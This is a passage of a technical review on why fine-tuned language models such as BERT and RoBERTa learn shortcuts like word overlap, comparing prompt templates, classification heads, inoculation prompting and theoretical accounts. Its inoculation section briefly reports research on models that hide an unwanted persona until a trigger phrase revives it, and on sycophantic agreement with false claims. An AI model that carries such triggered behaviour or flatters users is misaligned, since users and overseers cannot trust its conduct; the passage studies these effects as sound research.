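Kasa and colleagues trained every language model with a single random seed. Worst-group accuracy on this dataset had a standard deviation of 3.6 points over five runs of DistilBERT in *WILDS*, and of 2.0 points over five runs of BERT in Idrissi and colleagues' experiments. The standard deviation of the difference between two single runs would be $\sqrt{2}$ times as large, or roughly 3 to 5 points. The leads of 5.0, 2.0 and 5.2 points could therefore each be chance, although the fact that all three are in the same direction is mild evidence of a real difference.

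Other choices can matter more than the output layer. Kasa and colleagues' pretrained BERT with a head scored 44.8% on its worst group, while Idrissi and colleagues' scored 61.3%. Kasa and colleagues picked checkpoints by weighted F1, while Idrissi and colleagues used worst-group accuracy on validation data. The two studies may also have used different identity groups, since Kasa and colleagues list Jewish people separately, where *WILDS* has a broader group for other religions.

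The training objective is a further difficulty, because the masked-label model learns to predict words as well as labels. In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) tested such an objective on CivilComments with a text generator that had no pretraining. Worst-group accuracy was 35.4% when the model learned to predict both the comment's words and the label, and 35.7% when it learned to predict only the label. This suggests that word prediction alone does not improve worst-group accuracy, although a masked model might respond differently. The obvious control would be a BERT model with a classification head that also learns to predict hidden words in the comments.

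Kasa and colleagues suggest that models of this kind do better because they classify in a single pass, instead of scoring the whole text once for each label. That may explain their lead over the GPT-2 models described next, but it can't explain a lead over a classification head, which also needs only one pass.

### The dispute over generative classifiers

The 2026 study mainly examines a different kind of model, the generative classifier, which estimates how probable the whole text would be under each label and chooses the label that makes it most probable. Li and colleagues argue that such classifiers avoid shortcuts because they have to model the entire input. An ordinary classifier can stop learning once a shortcut gives the right answer for most examples.

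On CivilComments, Li and colleagues' generative classifier had a worst-group accuracy of 61.4%, compared with 53.3% for an ordinary classifier. But the generative classifier's overall accuracy was 79.8%, below the 88.6% from always answering "not toxic". It must have flagged many harmless comments, which again makes a high score on toxic groups easier to reach. Kasa and colleagues used GPT-2 as a generative classifier. At the large size, its overall accuracy was 90.0% and its worst-group accuracy was 36.7%. The pretrained version scored 32.8% on its worst group.

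Both groups also ran simulations in which a shortcut agreed with the label 90% of the time. Li and colleagues compared two classical methods, and the generative one barely used the shortcut as long as the genuine feature was reliable. When they made that feature noisier, the generative method did worse than the other. Kasa and colleagues compared two small neural networks with 17,410 and 18,440 parameters, and the generative one relied more on the shortcut. Generative classifiers can evidently rely on shortcuts too, and Li and colleagues agree that neither kind is always better.

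Settling this dispute would reveal little about prompts, because a masked-label model, like a prompted one, predicts the label from the text and does not need to estimate how probable the text is under each label.

Other recent comparisons of the two output layers measure different things. Kasa and colleagues (2025) deleted random tokens from the input of 12-layer models that had not been pretrained. For models with a head, weighted F1 fell by 10% when about 51% of the tokens were deleted, compared with only 34% for models with a masked label. When they replaced tokens with random ones, the thresholds were nearly equal, at 32% and 31%. Clavié and colleagues report only ordinary accuracy for ModernBERT-Large-Instruct. *Same Text, Different Prediction* (2026) covers the same families of classifier but examines whether a model's answer to a given text changes with the conditions it runs under.

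## Whether the wording of the prompt changes shortcut use

Kavumba and colleagues left open whether any prompt discourages a model from exploiting superficial cues. Studies of prompt wording in masked language models don't settle the question, because they mostly measured how fast a model learns, not which features it uses. They do cast doubt on whether such a model would follow an instruction to avoid a shortcut. Experiments on larger text generators suggest instructing the model to use the shortcut during training, then removing that instruction afterwards.

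### Instructive, irrelevant and misleading templates

A common explanation for why prompts work is that they describe the task, as instructions do for a person. *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?* (Webson and Pavlick, 2021) tested this explanation on natural language inference with more than 30 handwritten templates.

| Type | Templates | Example |
|---|---|---|
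| Instructive | 10 | premise Are we justified in saying that "hypothesis"? |
| Moderately misleading | 5 | premise Can that be paraphrased as: "hypothesis"? |
| Extremely misleading | 5 | premise Is this a sports news? hypothesis |
| Irrelevant | 5 | premise Single-family zoning is bad for American cities. "hypothesis"? |
| Null | 6 | premise [MASK] hypothesis |

The moderately misleading templates describe a task related to, but different from, inference. Someone who took the paraphrase question literally would answer "no" for nearly every pair. Of about 30 training pairs that one author checked, 17 were entailments but only one was a paraphrase.

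Webson and Pavlick's main masked language model was ALBERT, which they fine-tuned on RTE with "yes" for entailment and "no" for non-entailment. They used four random samples of the data at each training size. The table gives median accuracy, and the training sizes count examples from both classes.

| Training examples | Instructive | Irrelevant | Extremely misleading | Moderately misleading | Null |
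|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 58.3% | 63.0% | 58.8% | 56.5% | 55.6% |
| 16 | 67.0% | 67.9% | 63.9% | 60.8% | 57.2% |
| 32 | 70.2% | 72.9% | 70.8% | 65.2% | 63.2% |
| 64 | 75.5% | 74.9% | 75.1% | 73.1% | 70.0% |
| 128 | 78.3% | 76.7% | 78.0% | 77.4% | 73.3% |

ALBERT learned as fast when the prompt contained an irrelevant remark about zoning as when it contained an instructive question about entailment. The small differences between irrelevant and instructive prompts were not statistically significant. Results within the instructive category varied much more, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points across templates and samples at 32 examples.

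ALBERT learned more slowly with the moderately misleading templates. It reached 70.2% with 32 examples when the templates were instructive, and interpolating between the rows gives about 20 more examples for the moderately misleading ones to reach the same accuracy. By 128 examples the difference was less than a percentage point. Oddly, the extremely misleading templates did less harm, although their questions about sport or French have nothing to do with entailment. Webson and Pavlick found that neither misleading type was consistently worse across their other models, which were text generators.

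Removing the quotation marks and question marks from the irrelevant templates substantially lowered ALBERT's accuracy, but the same change made no significant difference to the instructive ones. So the model responds to the template's form and perhaps to some of its content, but apparently not to the instruction as such.

T0++, the largest instruction-trained model in the study, was a partial exception. It is a text generator with 11 billion parameters, trained on many tasks with written prompts, and its zero-shot accuracy differed significantly between instructive templates and every other type. Even so, it scored 78% on RTE with a template about whether the text was grammatical. All the texts are grammatical, so a model that followed this template would output "yes" every time and score 52.7%.

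### Answer words

The choice of answer words affected accuracy more than the template did. Webson and Pavlick compared 13 pairs of answer words: "yes" and "no", six pairs with a similar meaning, three reversed pairs and three arbitrary ones such as "cat" and "dog". With the same instructive template and 32 examples, ALBERT's median accuracy was 22.2 points higher when "yes" stood for entailment than when "no" did. The largest gap between template types with 32 examples was under 10 points.

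Models learned more slowly even when "yes" and "no" were replaced with sensible pairs such as "agree" and "disagree", which did not catch up until 256 examples. With many arbitrary pairs, the models struggled to reach 60% after 64 examples. In one comparison on a smaller T0 model, a template asking whether the paragraph starts with "the", answered with "yes" or "no", worked far better than a proper instruction answered with "cat" or "dog".

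Le Scao and Rush found that random names made little difference, as did Raman and colleagues. But Raman and colleagues trained on full datasets, and random names required roughly 150 extra examples in Le Scao and Rush's experiment, which is more than most of Webson and Pavlick's training sets contain.

A model that learns more slowly may still learn the same features. For example, a model trained to use "no" for entailment could learn to produce "no" whenever the words in the premise and hypothesis overlap. Testing this would require HANS scores for each pair of answer words, at equal accuracy on ordinary data, but Webson and Pavlick describe their HANS results only by template type.

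### The HANS results

The researchers' main test set, RTE, does not isolate a shortcut. Neither do two others they used, a deliberately difficult inference set and a test of what pronouns refer to. HANS does, and they tested ALBERT on it after few-shot training on RTE, but they call the results preliminary.

ALBERT did about equally well on HANS with instructive and irrelevant templates, but worse with misleading ones, especially on the non-entailed lexical-overlap pairs, which include the swap of the president and the doctor. Each run used the same training examples for every template, so the shortcuts in the data were also the same. The difference must therefore come from the template or its interaction with the examples. This is the best evidence from a masked model that wording can affect shortcut use, but the effect was to increase it, and no type of template did better than a plain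 instruction.

Two of the ten misleading templates may be responsible for the result. One reads, "Do most of the above words appear in the following passage?" and the other is a question about whether the hypothesis contains lots of similar words. Taken literally, these are instructions to follow the overlap rule, and the answer to the first is "yes" for virtually every pair in HANS. Comparing these two templates with the other eight would show whether ALBERT was following them, but Webson and Pavlick describe all ten together. The result could also reflect a general loss of accuracy, since some of the misleading templates made ALBERT worse at RTE too.

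Webson and Pavlick argue that their models cannot be relying only on shortcuts, because they transfer reasonably well to HANS. This answers a possible objection that instructions have no effect because the models use only shortcuts and never reason about entailment.

### Templates with no wording

Logan and colleagues removed the template's wording but kept the answer words. Their null prompts contain only the input and a [MASK], so a prompt for detecting duplicate questions consists of the first question, the second question and [MASK]. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on 16 examples per class with ten random seeds.

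| Task | Head | Handwritten template | Null template |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 51.0 | 63.9 | 59.9 |
| CB (F1) | 74.3 | 90.6 | 91.2 |
| MNLI, matched | 39.4 | 66.5 | 61.6 |
| MRPC (F1) | 77.8 | 74.1 | 76.1 |
| QNLI | 58.2 | 57.4 | 65.8 |
| QQP (F1) | 61.9 | 62.9 | 65.9 |
| RTE | 54.5 | 68.8 | 54.6 |
| SST-2 | 72.9 | 92.6 | 83.8 |
| Average | 61.3 | 72.1 | 69.9 |

CB is another small inference dataset. The average is only a rough guide because it mixes accuracy and F1, but by this measure the null template's lead over the head is about four fifths as large as the handwritten template's. Each template outperforms the other on four tasks. On RTE, the null template does no better than the head, which agrees with Webson and Pavlick's finding that null templates were the worst type on that dataset.

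Logan and colleagues also combined null templates with random answer words, which leaves no human design in the prompt. This combination still beat the head significantly on three tasks with RoBERTa and five with ALBERT. They conclude that some of the benefit of prompting comes from having the pretrained word-prediction layer fill a blank. None of their test sets separates shortcut use from understanding, so the study provides no direct evidence about shortcuts.

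The usual inference template, "premise? [MASK], hypothesis", is itself a null template with punctuation, which helps to interpret the other experiments. Webson and Pavlick make the same observation about the similar templates of Schick and Schütze. In Webson and Pavlick's tests, a bare hypothesis, blank and premise worked poorly, but the version with punctuation worked as well as an instruction. Kavumba and colleagues and Rajaee and colleagues used the usual template for inference, and the three alternatives that Utama and colleagues tried added at most a phrase such as "you are right". The HANS results from all three groups therefore come from prompts that contain no instruction. They show that the word-prediction layer alone does not prevent shortcut use, but not what effect an explicit instruction would have.

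### Telling a model to ignore the shortcut

The direct way to discourage a shortcut is to name it and tell the model not to use it. Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024) tried this without fine-tuning in *Prompting is a Double-Edged Sword*. They used CLIP for images and Llama-2, a text generator, for text, rather than masked language models. Their image tasks included Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which water birds usually appear against water, and CelebA, where the task is to classify the gender of people in photographs.

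| Dataset | Shortcut feature | Worst group, plain prompt | Worst group, "ignore" prompt | Average, plain prompt | Average, "ignore" prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Background | 59.4% | 61.4% | 92.0% | 92.6% |
| CelebA | Hair colour | 77.7% | 86.7% | 81.1% | 90.3% |
| CivilComments | Identity mentions | 59.3% | 52.8% | 85.8% | 87.4% |
| MNLI | Negation words | 76.5% | 78.0% | 84.8% | 80.6% |

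Setlur and colleagues conclude that the instruction did not substantially help the worst group. That is a fair summary of the four datasets together, where worst-group accuracy rose by an average of 1.5 points, but not of each one. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose by 9 points. Average accuracy rose by just as much, so the gap between them did not shrink. The new prompt probably made CLIP a better classifier in general. On MNLI, the gap narrowed from about 8 points to under 3, mostly because average accuracy fell.

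The drop on CivilComments is hard to interpret because the plain prompt already told Llama-2 to ignore references to religion, race and gender. The other version only added a sentence describing the model as "not biased" by them. The experiment compared one warning with two, so it does not show the effect of adding a warning to a prompt that has none.

The models could recognise the shortcut features well. When the prompt asked only about the feature, such as whether a sentence contains negation, worst-group accuracy was between 87% and 95%. Setlur and colleagues explain mathematically why naming a shortcut feature in the prompt can be of little help in image-caption models like CLIP. If water birds nearly always appear on water in the pretraining data, the captions "water bird" and "water" go with almost the same images. The model then learns nearly identical vectors for the two descriptions,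 so naming the background does little to help it separate the bird from the background. The proof covers a simplified image-caption model and does not apply to BERT.

A description of the shortcut was more useful for sorting the training data. Setlur and colleagues had Llama-2 label each training example for the shortcut feature, divided the data into groups by label and feature, and trained a classifier to reduce the loss on its worst group. For text, the classifier was a linear head on vectors from a fine-tuned RoBERTa, which never received the description in its input. Worst-group accuracy on MNLI was 81.3%, compared with 67.3% after ordinary training, while average accuracy fell from 87.7% to 84.6%.

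### Asking for the shortcut during training

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) instructed the model in every training input to use the shortcut, then removed the instruction at test time.

In one experiment, Wichers and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct to rate restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. Each review came with tags for the topics it mentioned, such as food, service or ambiance. They selected the training data so that reviews mentioning ambiance always had a rating of 3 or 4 and all others had 0, 1 or 2. They reversed this link in the test data, so a model that relied on the tag would do badly. The most successful type of training instruction stated the pattern: "Reviews with the ambiance category have higher sentiment than other reviews."

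Each condition included at least ten trained models. Ordinary training on the biased data lowered accuracy on the reversed test set, and training with the best of six instructions that named the shortcut feature recovered most of the loss. Even the worst of the six did substantially better than ordinary training with a corrective instruction added only at test time. Instructions that named the wrong feature, such as food or shoe size, worked much less well, so the benefit does not come merely from using different text in training and testing. The method also worked when food was the shortcut and the reviews had no tags.

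Wichers and colleagues explain this as a matter of what is left to learn. If the instruction already makes the model use the shortcut, its answers fit the biased data from the start, and training has less reason to change the weights in that direction. Their simplified model can be written as

$$T_{\text{after}} = T_{\text{before}} + k\,(T^* - T_{\text{prompted}})$$

Here $T_{\text{before}}$ and $T_{\text{after}}$ are the model's reliance on the shortcut before and after training, both without the instruction. $T_{\text{prompted}}$ is the untrained model's reliance with the instruction, and $T^*$ is the level of reliance that best fits the training data. When the model is trained with the instruction, $k$ is the share of what it learns that carries over to inputs without the instruction.

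Reliance can be measured as the drop in accuracy when the link between feature and label is reversed. Suppose this drop is 5 points before training, training on the biased data pushes it toward 60, and $k$ is 1. Ordinary training then raises the drop to 60. If the model is instead trained with an instruction that already raises the drop to 45, training adds only 15 points, and the drop is 20 once the instruction is removed. An instruction that has no effect on the model before training gives no protection.

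The formula predicts that instructions that bring out more of the shortcut beforehand should protect better. In the review experiment, the correlation between how much an instruction brought out the shortcut and how well it protected was 0.90. That figure includes neutral and unrelated instructions, so it may partly reflect whether an instruction names the right feature. In three other settings, the correlation was between 0.57 and 0.69.

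In Gao, Zhang and colleagues' experiment on Llama and Qwen, a training-time warning against relying on shared words barely changed HANS accuracy once the warning was removed. This may be because, according to the formula, a warning that reduced reliance during training would leave more of the shortcut for fine-tuning to learn, while one that had no effect would change nothing.

Inoculation does not remove the shortcut from the model. When Wichers and colleagues put the instruction back at test time, the inoculated review model relied on the ambiance tag more than before. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also titled *Inoculation Prompting*, suggest that such models may learn to show the behaviour only when a trigger is present. In an extreme example from *Conditional misalignment* (2026), inoculated models never adopted an unwanted persona without a prompt, but adopted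 it 90% of the time with the training instruction. Slight paraphrases of the instruction also brought the persona back. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that prompts were most likely to revive a behaviour when they put the model in an internal state similar to the one during training, and that similar wording was a weaker predictor.

### Conditions for masked language models

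For inoculation to work on BERT or RoBERTa as the formula describes, the instruction must first increase the pretrained model's use of the shortcut. Webson and Pavlick's results make this doubtful, since ALBERT responded to an instruction much as it did to a remark about zoning. Larger models can also fail to meet this condition. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that many inoculation prompts did not bring out the unwanted trait before training. However, the condition may not be necessary. Wichers and colleagues also trained a Qwen 2 model on code that passes a given test without solving the problem. None of their instructions made the model write such code before this training, but training with them still reduced the behaviour.

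The model would also have to retain what it learned about the task when the template changes. A prompted masked model always needs a blank to fill, so removing the instruction means switching to another template, and a small model trained on 48 pairs might lose much of its accuracy. The instruction should also bring out the shortcut without bringing out the skill. Wichers and colleagues found that a request for playful answers made a model more empathetic before training, and that training with this request taught it less empathy. Word overlap and entailment often occur together, so a question about shared words could have a similar side effect.

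If the mechanism is right, prompt-based fine-tuning may have an advantage over fine-tuning with a classification head. The classification head is randomly initialized, so the model's answers before training are arbitrary, and no instruction added to the input can make them follow the shortcut.

Wichers and colleagues tested only text generators. The closest experiment on a masked model is Webson and Pavlick's HANS test, because it includes two training templates that ask about shared words. But Webson and Pavlick appear to have used the same template for training and testing, whereas inoculation changes it for testing. One could train ALBERT with "Do most of the above words appear in the following passage?" and test it on HANS with an instructive template. Models trained with an irrelevant template and tested with the same instructive one would control for the effect of changing templates.

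Such a test would need both halves of HANS, since an inoculated ALBERT might just answer "yes" less often. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* reports a similar limit for models that agree with users' false claims. After inoculation, these models rarely gave the correct answer instead.

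## Why the output layer might matter

The wording of a prompt seems to have little effect on which features a masked language model uses, so any advantage of prompt-based fine-tuning over head fine-tuning probably comes from the output layer. One proposed reason a pretrained output layer might help is that training through a random head may damage the pretrained features. Another is that a prompted model may need to change so little that it keeps most of its pretrained behaviour. Neither explains why prompted models learn the overlap rule. They may learn it because the training data rarely contradict it and word overlap is easy to learn. This explanation fits the overlap results best, but it gives little reason to expect prompt-based and head fine-tuning to differ.

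### Feature distortion

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, analysed a simplified network with two linear layers:

$$f(x) = v^\top B x$$

Here $B$ is a matrix of pretrained weights that turns an input $x$ into features, and $v$ is the new head. For one training example with correct output $y$, the error is $e = v^\top Bx - y$ and the loss is $e^2$. Its derivatives are

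$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial v} = 2e\,Bx, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial B} = 2e\,v\,x^\top$$

The change in $B$ is proportional to the error and to the head's weights. It also contains $x^\top$, so it does not change the features of an input orthogonal to $x$. Fine-tuning therefore changes the features of inputs that resemble the training data and leaves others unchanged, although all inputs pass through the same head.

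Suppose there are two input dimensions and one feature, with $B = (1, 1)$, and the correct output is always twice the feature, so the right head is $v = 2$. The only training input is (1, 0) and the later test input is (0, 1), both with a correct output of 2. With a random head of 0.5, the model predicts 0.5 for the training input, so the error is −1.5. The derivative of the squared error is 2 × (−1.5) × 1 = −3 for the head and 2 × (−1.5) × 0.5 = −1.5 for the first entry of $B$. At a learning rate of 0.1, the head moves to 0.80 and the first entry of $B$ to 1.15. The second entry stays at 1.

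| Starting head | Head, one step | $B$, one step | Head, end | $B$, end | Prediction for (0, 1), end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (random) | 0.80 | (1.15, 1) | 1.29 | (1.55, 1) | 1.29 |
| 1.6 (nearly right) | 1.68 | (1.13, 1) | 1.71 | (1.17, 1) | 1.71 |
| 2 (fitted) | 2 | (1, 1) | 2 | (1, 1) | 2 |

The end values assume very small steps, which keep $v^2 - b_1^2$ constant, where $b_1$ is the first entry of $B$. All three models end up fitting the training example perfectly, but the one that started from a random head predicts 1.29 for the new input instead of 2.

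The damage depends more on the total distance the head has to move than on large early errors, which are the usual explanation. In the first step, the nearly right head changes $B$ almost as much as the random one does, because its smaller error is multiplied by a larger weight. Kumar and colleagues' main theorem gives a minimum error on new data that increases with the mismatch between the starting head and the right one. This minimum holds at every point in training, so stopping early does not help.

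They tested the idea on image classifiers, using six training sets and ten test sets from other sources. Linear probing trains only the head. The last method in the table is the LPFT procedure, which Raman and colleagues later applied to RoBERTa.

| Method | Same source | Other sources |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning from a random head | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear probing | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Linear probing, then fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

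The accuracies agree with the theory, but a direct measurement of the features agrees less well. On a dataset of animal photographs, ordinary fine-tuning moved the features of images from the training source by 0.0188 on average and those of other images by 0.0167, a much smaller difference than the linear model suggests. Starting from a fitted head reduced both distances to about 0.001. A random head therefore does make the network's features change more, but by similar amounts for both kinds of image.

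For text, the best support comes from Raman and colleagues' attacks on RoBERTa, where removing the random dense layer gave a head-tuned model most of the benefit of a single prompt. The HANS results are harder to explain by random weights, because Utama and colleagues' prompted RoBERTa-large had none and still lost more than half of the gap between its "entailment" rates on the two halves of HANS. Some distortion is possible even with a prompt, because the word-prediction layer starts at 51% on MNLI and so is not yet fitted to the task. If that distortion explains the loss, however, the random head is not the main cause.

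The effect of training size is also a problem for this explanation. Kumar and colleagues found a large difference with training sets of 20,000 to over a million images. In Liu and colleagues' inference experiments with BERT-base, the average advantage of prompting on data from other sources had essentially disappeared by about 1,000 training examples. If a random head did lasting damage, prompting should have kept its advantage.

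The theory also assumes that the training data are enough to identify the right head. Suppose a pretrained network has one feature for word overlap and another for entailment, and the two agree on every training pair. Linear probing could then put its weight on either feature, even if neither was distorted. Feature distortion explains how good features are damaged, but not what determines whether a model relies on a good feature or on a shortcut that fits the same data.

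### Small changes from a good start

Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, proposed that a suitable prompt puts the model so close to a solution that fine-tuning barely has to change it. Its output is then nearly a linear function of the change in its weights:

$$f(x;\theta) \approx f(x;\theta_0) + \nabla f(x;\theta_0)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0)$$

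Here $\theta_0$ is the pretrained weights and $\theta$ the fine-tuned ones. The gradient $\nabla f(x;\theta_0)$ has one number per weight, which is how strongly that weight affects the output for $x$. Fine-tuning then amounts to fitting a linear model with these gradients as its features. One step of gradient descent on a training example $x'$ changes the output for another input $x$ by about

$$-\eta\,\chi\,K(x,x'), \qquad K(x,x') = \nabla f(x;\theta_0)\cdot\nabla f(x';\theta_0)$$

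where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\chi$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the output. The function $K$, called a kernel, measures how similar the two inputs are to the pretrained model. Fine-tuning shows kernel behaviour if the linear approximation holds and the gradients stay about the same throughout training.

In the two-layer example, the linear approximation is more accurate when the head starts out nearly right, because the weights move less. After one step from the random head, the model predicts 0.92 for the training input, while the linear formula gives 0.875. After one step from the nearly right head, the model predicts 1.895 and the formula gives 1.885.

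Malladi and colleagues prove that, under some technical assumptions about the network, prompt-based fine-tuning shows kernel behaviour if $\chi$ goes to zero for every example of the prompted task as the pretrained network gets wider. That is, a wide enough network would already solve the task before any fine-tuning. A model with a randomly initialised head cannot meet this condition, however good the pretrained network is.

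They checked the condition roughly by comparing RoBERTa-base with the wider RoBERTa-large on nine tasks, which did not include MNLI or SNLI. The average size of $\chi$ fell on four tasks, stayed the same on two and rose on three. These results offer little support for the condition, but RoBERTa-large also has more layers, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of width.

The evidence for kernel behaviour itself is better, but varies by task. Malladi and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-base with prompts on 14 tasks, using 16 or 64 examples per class, and found consistent kernel behaviour on eight. The table shows how much of fine-tuning's improvement the linear approximation reproduces at 64 examples per class. MR is another set of film reviews.

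| Task | Zero-shot | Linear approximation | Fine-tuned | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 79.0% | 88.6% | 89.3% | 93% |
| MR | 71.9% | 85.0% | 86.0% | 93% |
| QNLI | 51.2% | 60.4% | 74.2% | 40% |
| MNLI | 48.1% | 55.1% | 67.9% | 35% |
| SNLI | 49.8% | 56.9% | 76.9% | 26% |

The approximation works well for sentiment classification but poorly for natural language inference. With 16 examples per class, it did worse than the untrained model on MNLI (43.6%) and SNLI (47.2%). Most of the experiments on word overlap used these two datasets, so the kernel account doesn't apply to the tasks where it would be most useful.

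Malladi and colleagues suspect the template, because putting "maybe" between a premise and a hypothesis makes an ungrammatical sentence. On SST-2, a sentiment task, they removed all of the template's text except the blank. Fine-tuned accuracy stayed at about 88%, but the accuracy of a classifier built from the kernel fell from 88.3% to 78.3%. A template can therefore affect how much a model has to change without affecting its final accuracy.

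Their comparison with classification heads also helps separate this account from feature distortion, because they fitted every head by linear probing before fine-tuning. On SST-2 with 64 examples per class, the kernel classifier was 7.9 points less accurate than fine-tuning when both used a fitted head, but only 0.5 points less accurate when both used a prompt. Replacing a head's random weights with fitted ones is evidently not enough to produce kernel behaviour. Fitted heads were also not competitive with prompts in the few-shot setting. With 16 examples per class on MNLI, fine-tuning reached 38.7% from a fitted head and 56.8% with a prompt, perhaps because 48 pairs are too few to fit a good head.

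Small changes would not necessarily prevent shortcuts. By the kernel formula, training on an entailed pair raises the "yes" score of any pair with similar gradients. If the pretrained model's gradients for the president and doctor pair resemble those for ordinary entailed pairs with many shared words, even a small update will push the model towards the wrong answer on that pair. Malladi and colleagues ran no challenge sets, so it is unknown whether the gradients are this similar. Utama and colleagues' weight penalty improved all three challenge scores, which suggests that staying close to the pretrained weights does help, and that a prompt alone does not keep the model close enough.

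### Extractability and counterexamples

In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) asked why BERT, after training on MNLI, does not use information about who did what to whom on HANS, even though its vectors contain that information. They proposed that whether a model uses the intended feature or a shortcut depends on how easily it can extract each from its pretrained representation, and on how many training examples contain the shortcut without the intended feature.

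Lovering and colleagues measured extractability with a method from *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020). A classifier learns to detect the feature from a small block of examples, and its probabilities determine how many bits it takes to encode the labels of the next block. The classifier then trains on that block as well, and the process repeats. The total number of bits is low for a feature the classifier learns quickly. The researchers divided the shortcut's total by the intended feature's, so a ratio above 1 means the intended feature is easier to extract.

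In their first experiment, a small network without pretraining classified sequences of ten numbers. The shortcut was always the presence of the number 2. When the intended feature was the presence of the number 1, which is about as easy to detect, the network learned the right rule even when only 0.1% of the training data contradicted the shortcut. When the intended feature was that the first and last numbers match, which is much harder to detect (a ratio of 0.001), the network kept making errors even when a large share of the data contradicted the shortcut.

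The second experiment used pretrained models and 20 training sets of artificial English sentences, which the models had to classify as grammatical or ungrammatical. For example, "No student who was wrong ever resigned" is grammatical, but "The student who was not wrong ever resigned" is not. A model could learn that "ever" must be in the scope of a negation, or just look for a negation word. Each training set started with 2,000 sentences on which the two rules agreed, and Lovering and colleagues added counterexamples at rates from 0% to 50%. They recorded the lowest rate at which a model classified sentences almost perfectly.

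The easier the intended feature was to extract relative to the shortcut, the fewer counterexamples the models needed (rank correlation −0.82 for BERT and −0.74 for RoBERTa). When the intended feature was the easier one, some models learned it without any counterexamples. Lovering and colleagues note that this does not establish causation. The correlation is also less surprising than it sounds. Their extractability classifier updates all of the model's weights, so they were in effect using how fast a model learns each feature separately to predict which one it learns when both are present.

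*Learning Which Features Matter* varied the amount of pretraining instead. The study paired four linguistic features with five superficial ones and fine-tuned 13 RoBERTa models on training sets where either feature in a pair predicted the label. Twelve of the models had seen between 1 million and 1 billion words in pretraining, and RoBERTa-base had seen about 30 billion. In the test items, the two features predicted different labels. In some runs, examples where the superficial feature predicted the wrong label replaced up to 1% of the 10,000 training examples.

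| Words in pretraining | Counterexamples needed for the linguistic rule to start winning |
|---|---|
| 1 million | More than 1% |
| 10 million or 100 million | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| 30 billion (RoBERTa-base) | About 0%, but with mixed results |

Most of the models with less pretraining could learn the linguistic features when no superficial feature competed with them, so they did not lack the necessary information. Whether models preferred grammar also depended on the superficial feature. The models rarely relied on sentence length but strongly preferred capitalisation to grammar. RoBERTa-base usually ignored whether a sentence contained "the", even when this predicted the label perfectly. A preference for grammar over one shortcut is therefore weak evidence about word overlap, which the study did not test.

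### Counterexamples in MNLI

MNLI has 261 counterexamples to the overlap rule among 392,702 pairs, or 0.07%. This is below the lowest non-zero rate in either study, but the comparison is misleading because complete overlap is rare in MNLI. Of the pairs with complete overlap, 10.8% contradict the rule. In Lovering and colleagues' design, where the shortcut appears in about half of the sentences, a similar share corresponds to a counterexample rate of nearly 6%. By that measure, MNLI contains a fair amount of evidence against the rule, though about half of it involves negation and could teach a second shortcut instead.

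The amount of evidence differs between the three forms of the rule. McCoy and colleagues give nested counts, in which lexical overlap includes subsequences, and subsequences include constituents. Subtracting the nested counts gives separate counts that match the three parts of HANS. The last column is the average number of counterexamples in a sample of 512 pairs per class.

| Form of the rule | Supporting | Contradicting | Ratio | Contradicting, K = 512 |
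|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap only | 884 | 189 | 5 to 1 | 0.74 |
| Subsequence, not constituent | 270 | 14 | 19 to 1 | 0.05 |
| Constituent | 1,004 | 58 | 17 to 1 | 0.23 |
| All | 2,158 | 261 | 8 to 1 | 1.02 |

About 36% of samples of this size contain no counterexamples. Excluding counterexamples that involve negation raises the figure to 61%.

Based on these counts, models should do worst on the subsequence part of HANS and best on lexical overlap. Kavumba and colleagues' models, trained on 48 pairs from MNLI or SNLI, showed this order. But an MNLI sample of 48 pairs almost never includes a counterexample of any form, so the counts can't have caused the order there. Utama and colleagues' RoBERTa-large also did best on lexical overlap before any fine-tuning. A pretrained model may just be less likely to follow some forms of the rule than others.

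### What a model can learn from 48 pairs

Kavumba and colleagues' MNLI models answered "entailment" for 93% of the non-entailed HANS pairs, averaged over three runs. With an average that high, the models must have learned the overlap rule in every run. Yet about three quarters of 48-pair samples from MNLI contain no pair with complete overlap. If each run used a different sample, the chance that all three samples included such a pair is under 2%, so a model probably does not need to see complete overlap to learn the rule.

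The model may learn from pairs with partial overlap that more shared words make "yes" more likely. HANS pairs share all of their words, so such a model would answer "yes" to nearly all of them.

Shortcut reliance may also come from a preference that exists before fine-tuning. Pretraining may make word overlap easier to learn than grammar, which would only show once fine-tuning begins. BERT, at least, can't start with a ready-made overlap rule, because Rajaee and colleagues' zero-shot BERT answered "entailment" for only about half of the HANS pairs.

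Rajaee and colleagues' samples help to distinguish these possibilities because they were balanced across four bands of word overlap, which removed most of the connection between overlap and label. If partial overlap in the sample were the whole cause, the bias should have mostly disappeared, but BERT still answered "entailment" for 84% of the non-entailed HANS pairs. It barely distinguished the two halves of HANS even though about a sixth of its training pairs were non-entailments from the highest-overlap band, a much higher rate of counterexamples than in MNLI. This resembles the number sequences in which the intended feature was hard to extract. However, the bands are broad, so some connection between overlap and label may have survived within them.

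### Where the predictions differ

The next table compares the explanations with the main findings. A dash means that the explanation makes no clear prediction.

| Finding | Feature distortion | Small changes | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted models adopt the overlap rule | Strains | Strains | Fits |
| The number of examples matters more than the number of steps | – | – | Fits |
| A penalty on weight changes helps | Partly fits | Fits | Partly fits |
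| Removing the random dense layer makes RoBERTa harder to fool | Fits | Partly fits | – |
| The average advantage of prompting fades with more data | Strains | Fits | Partly fits |

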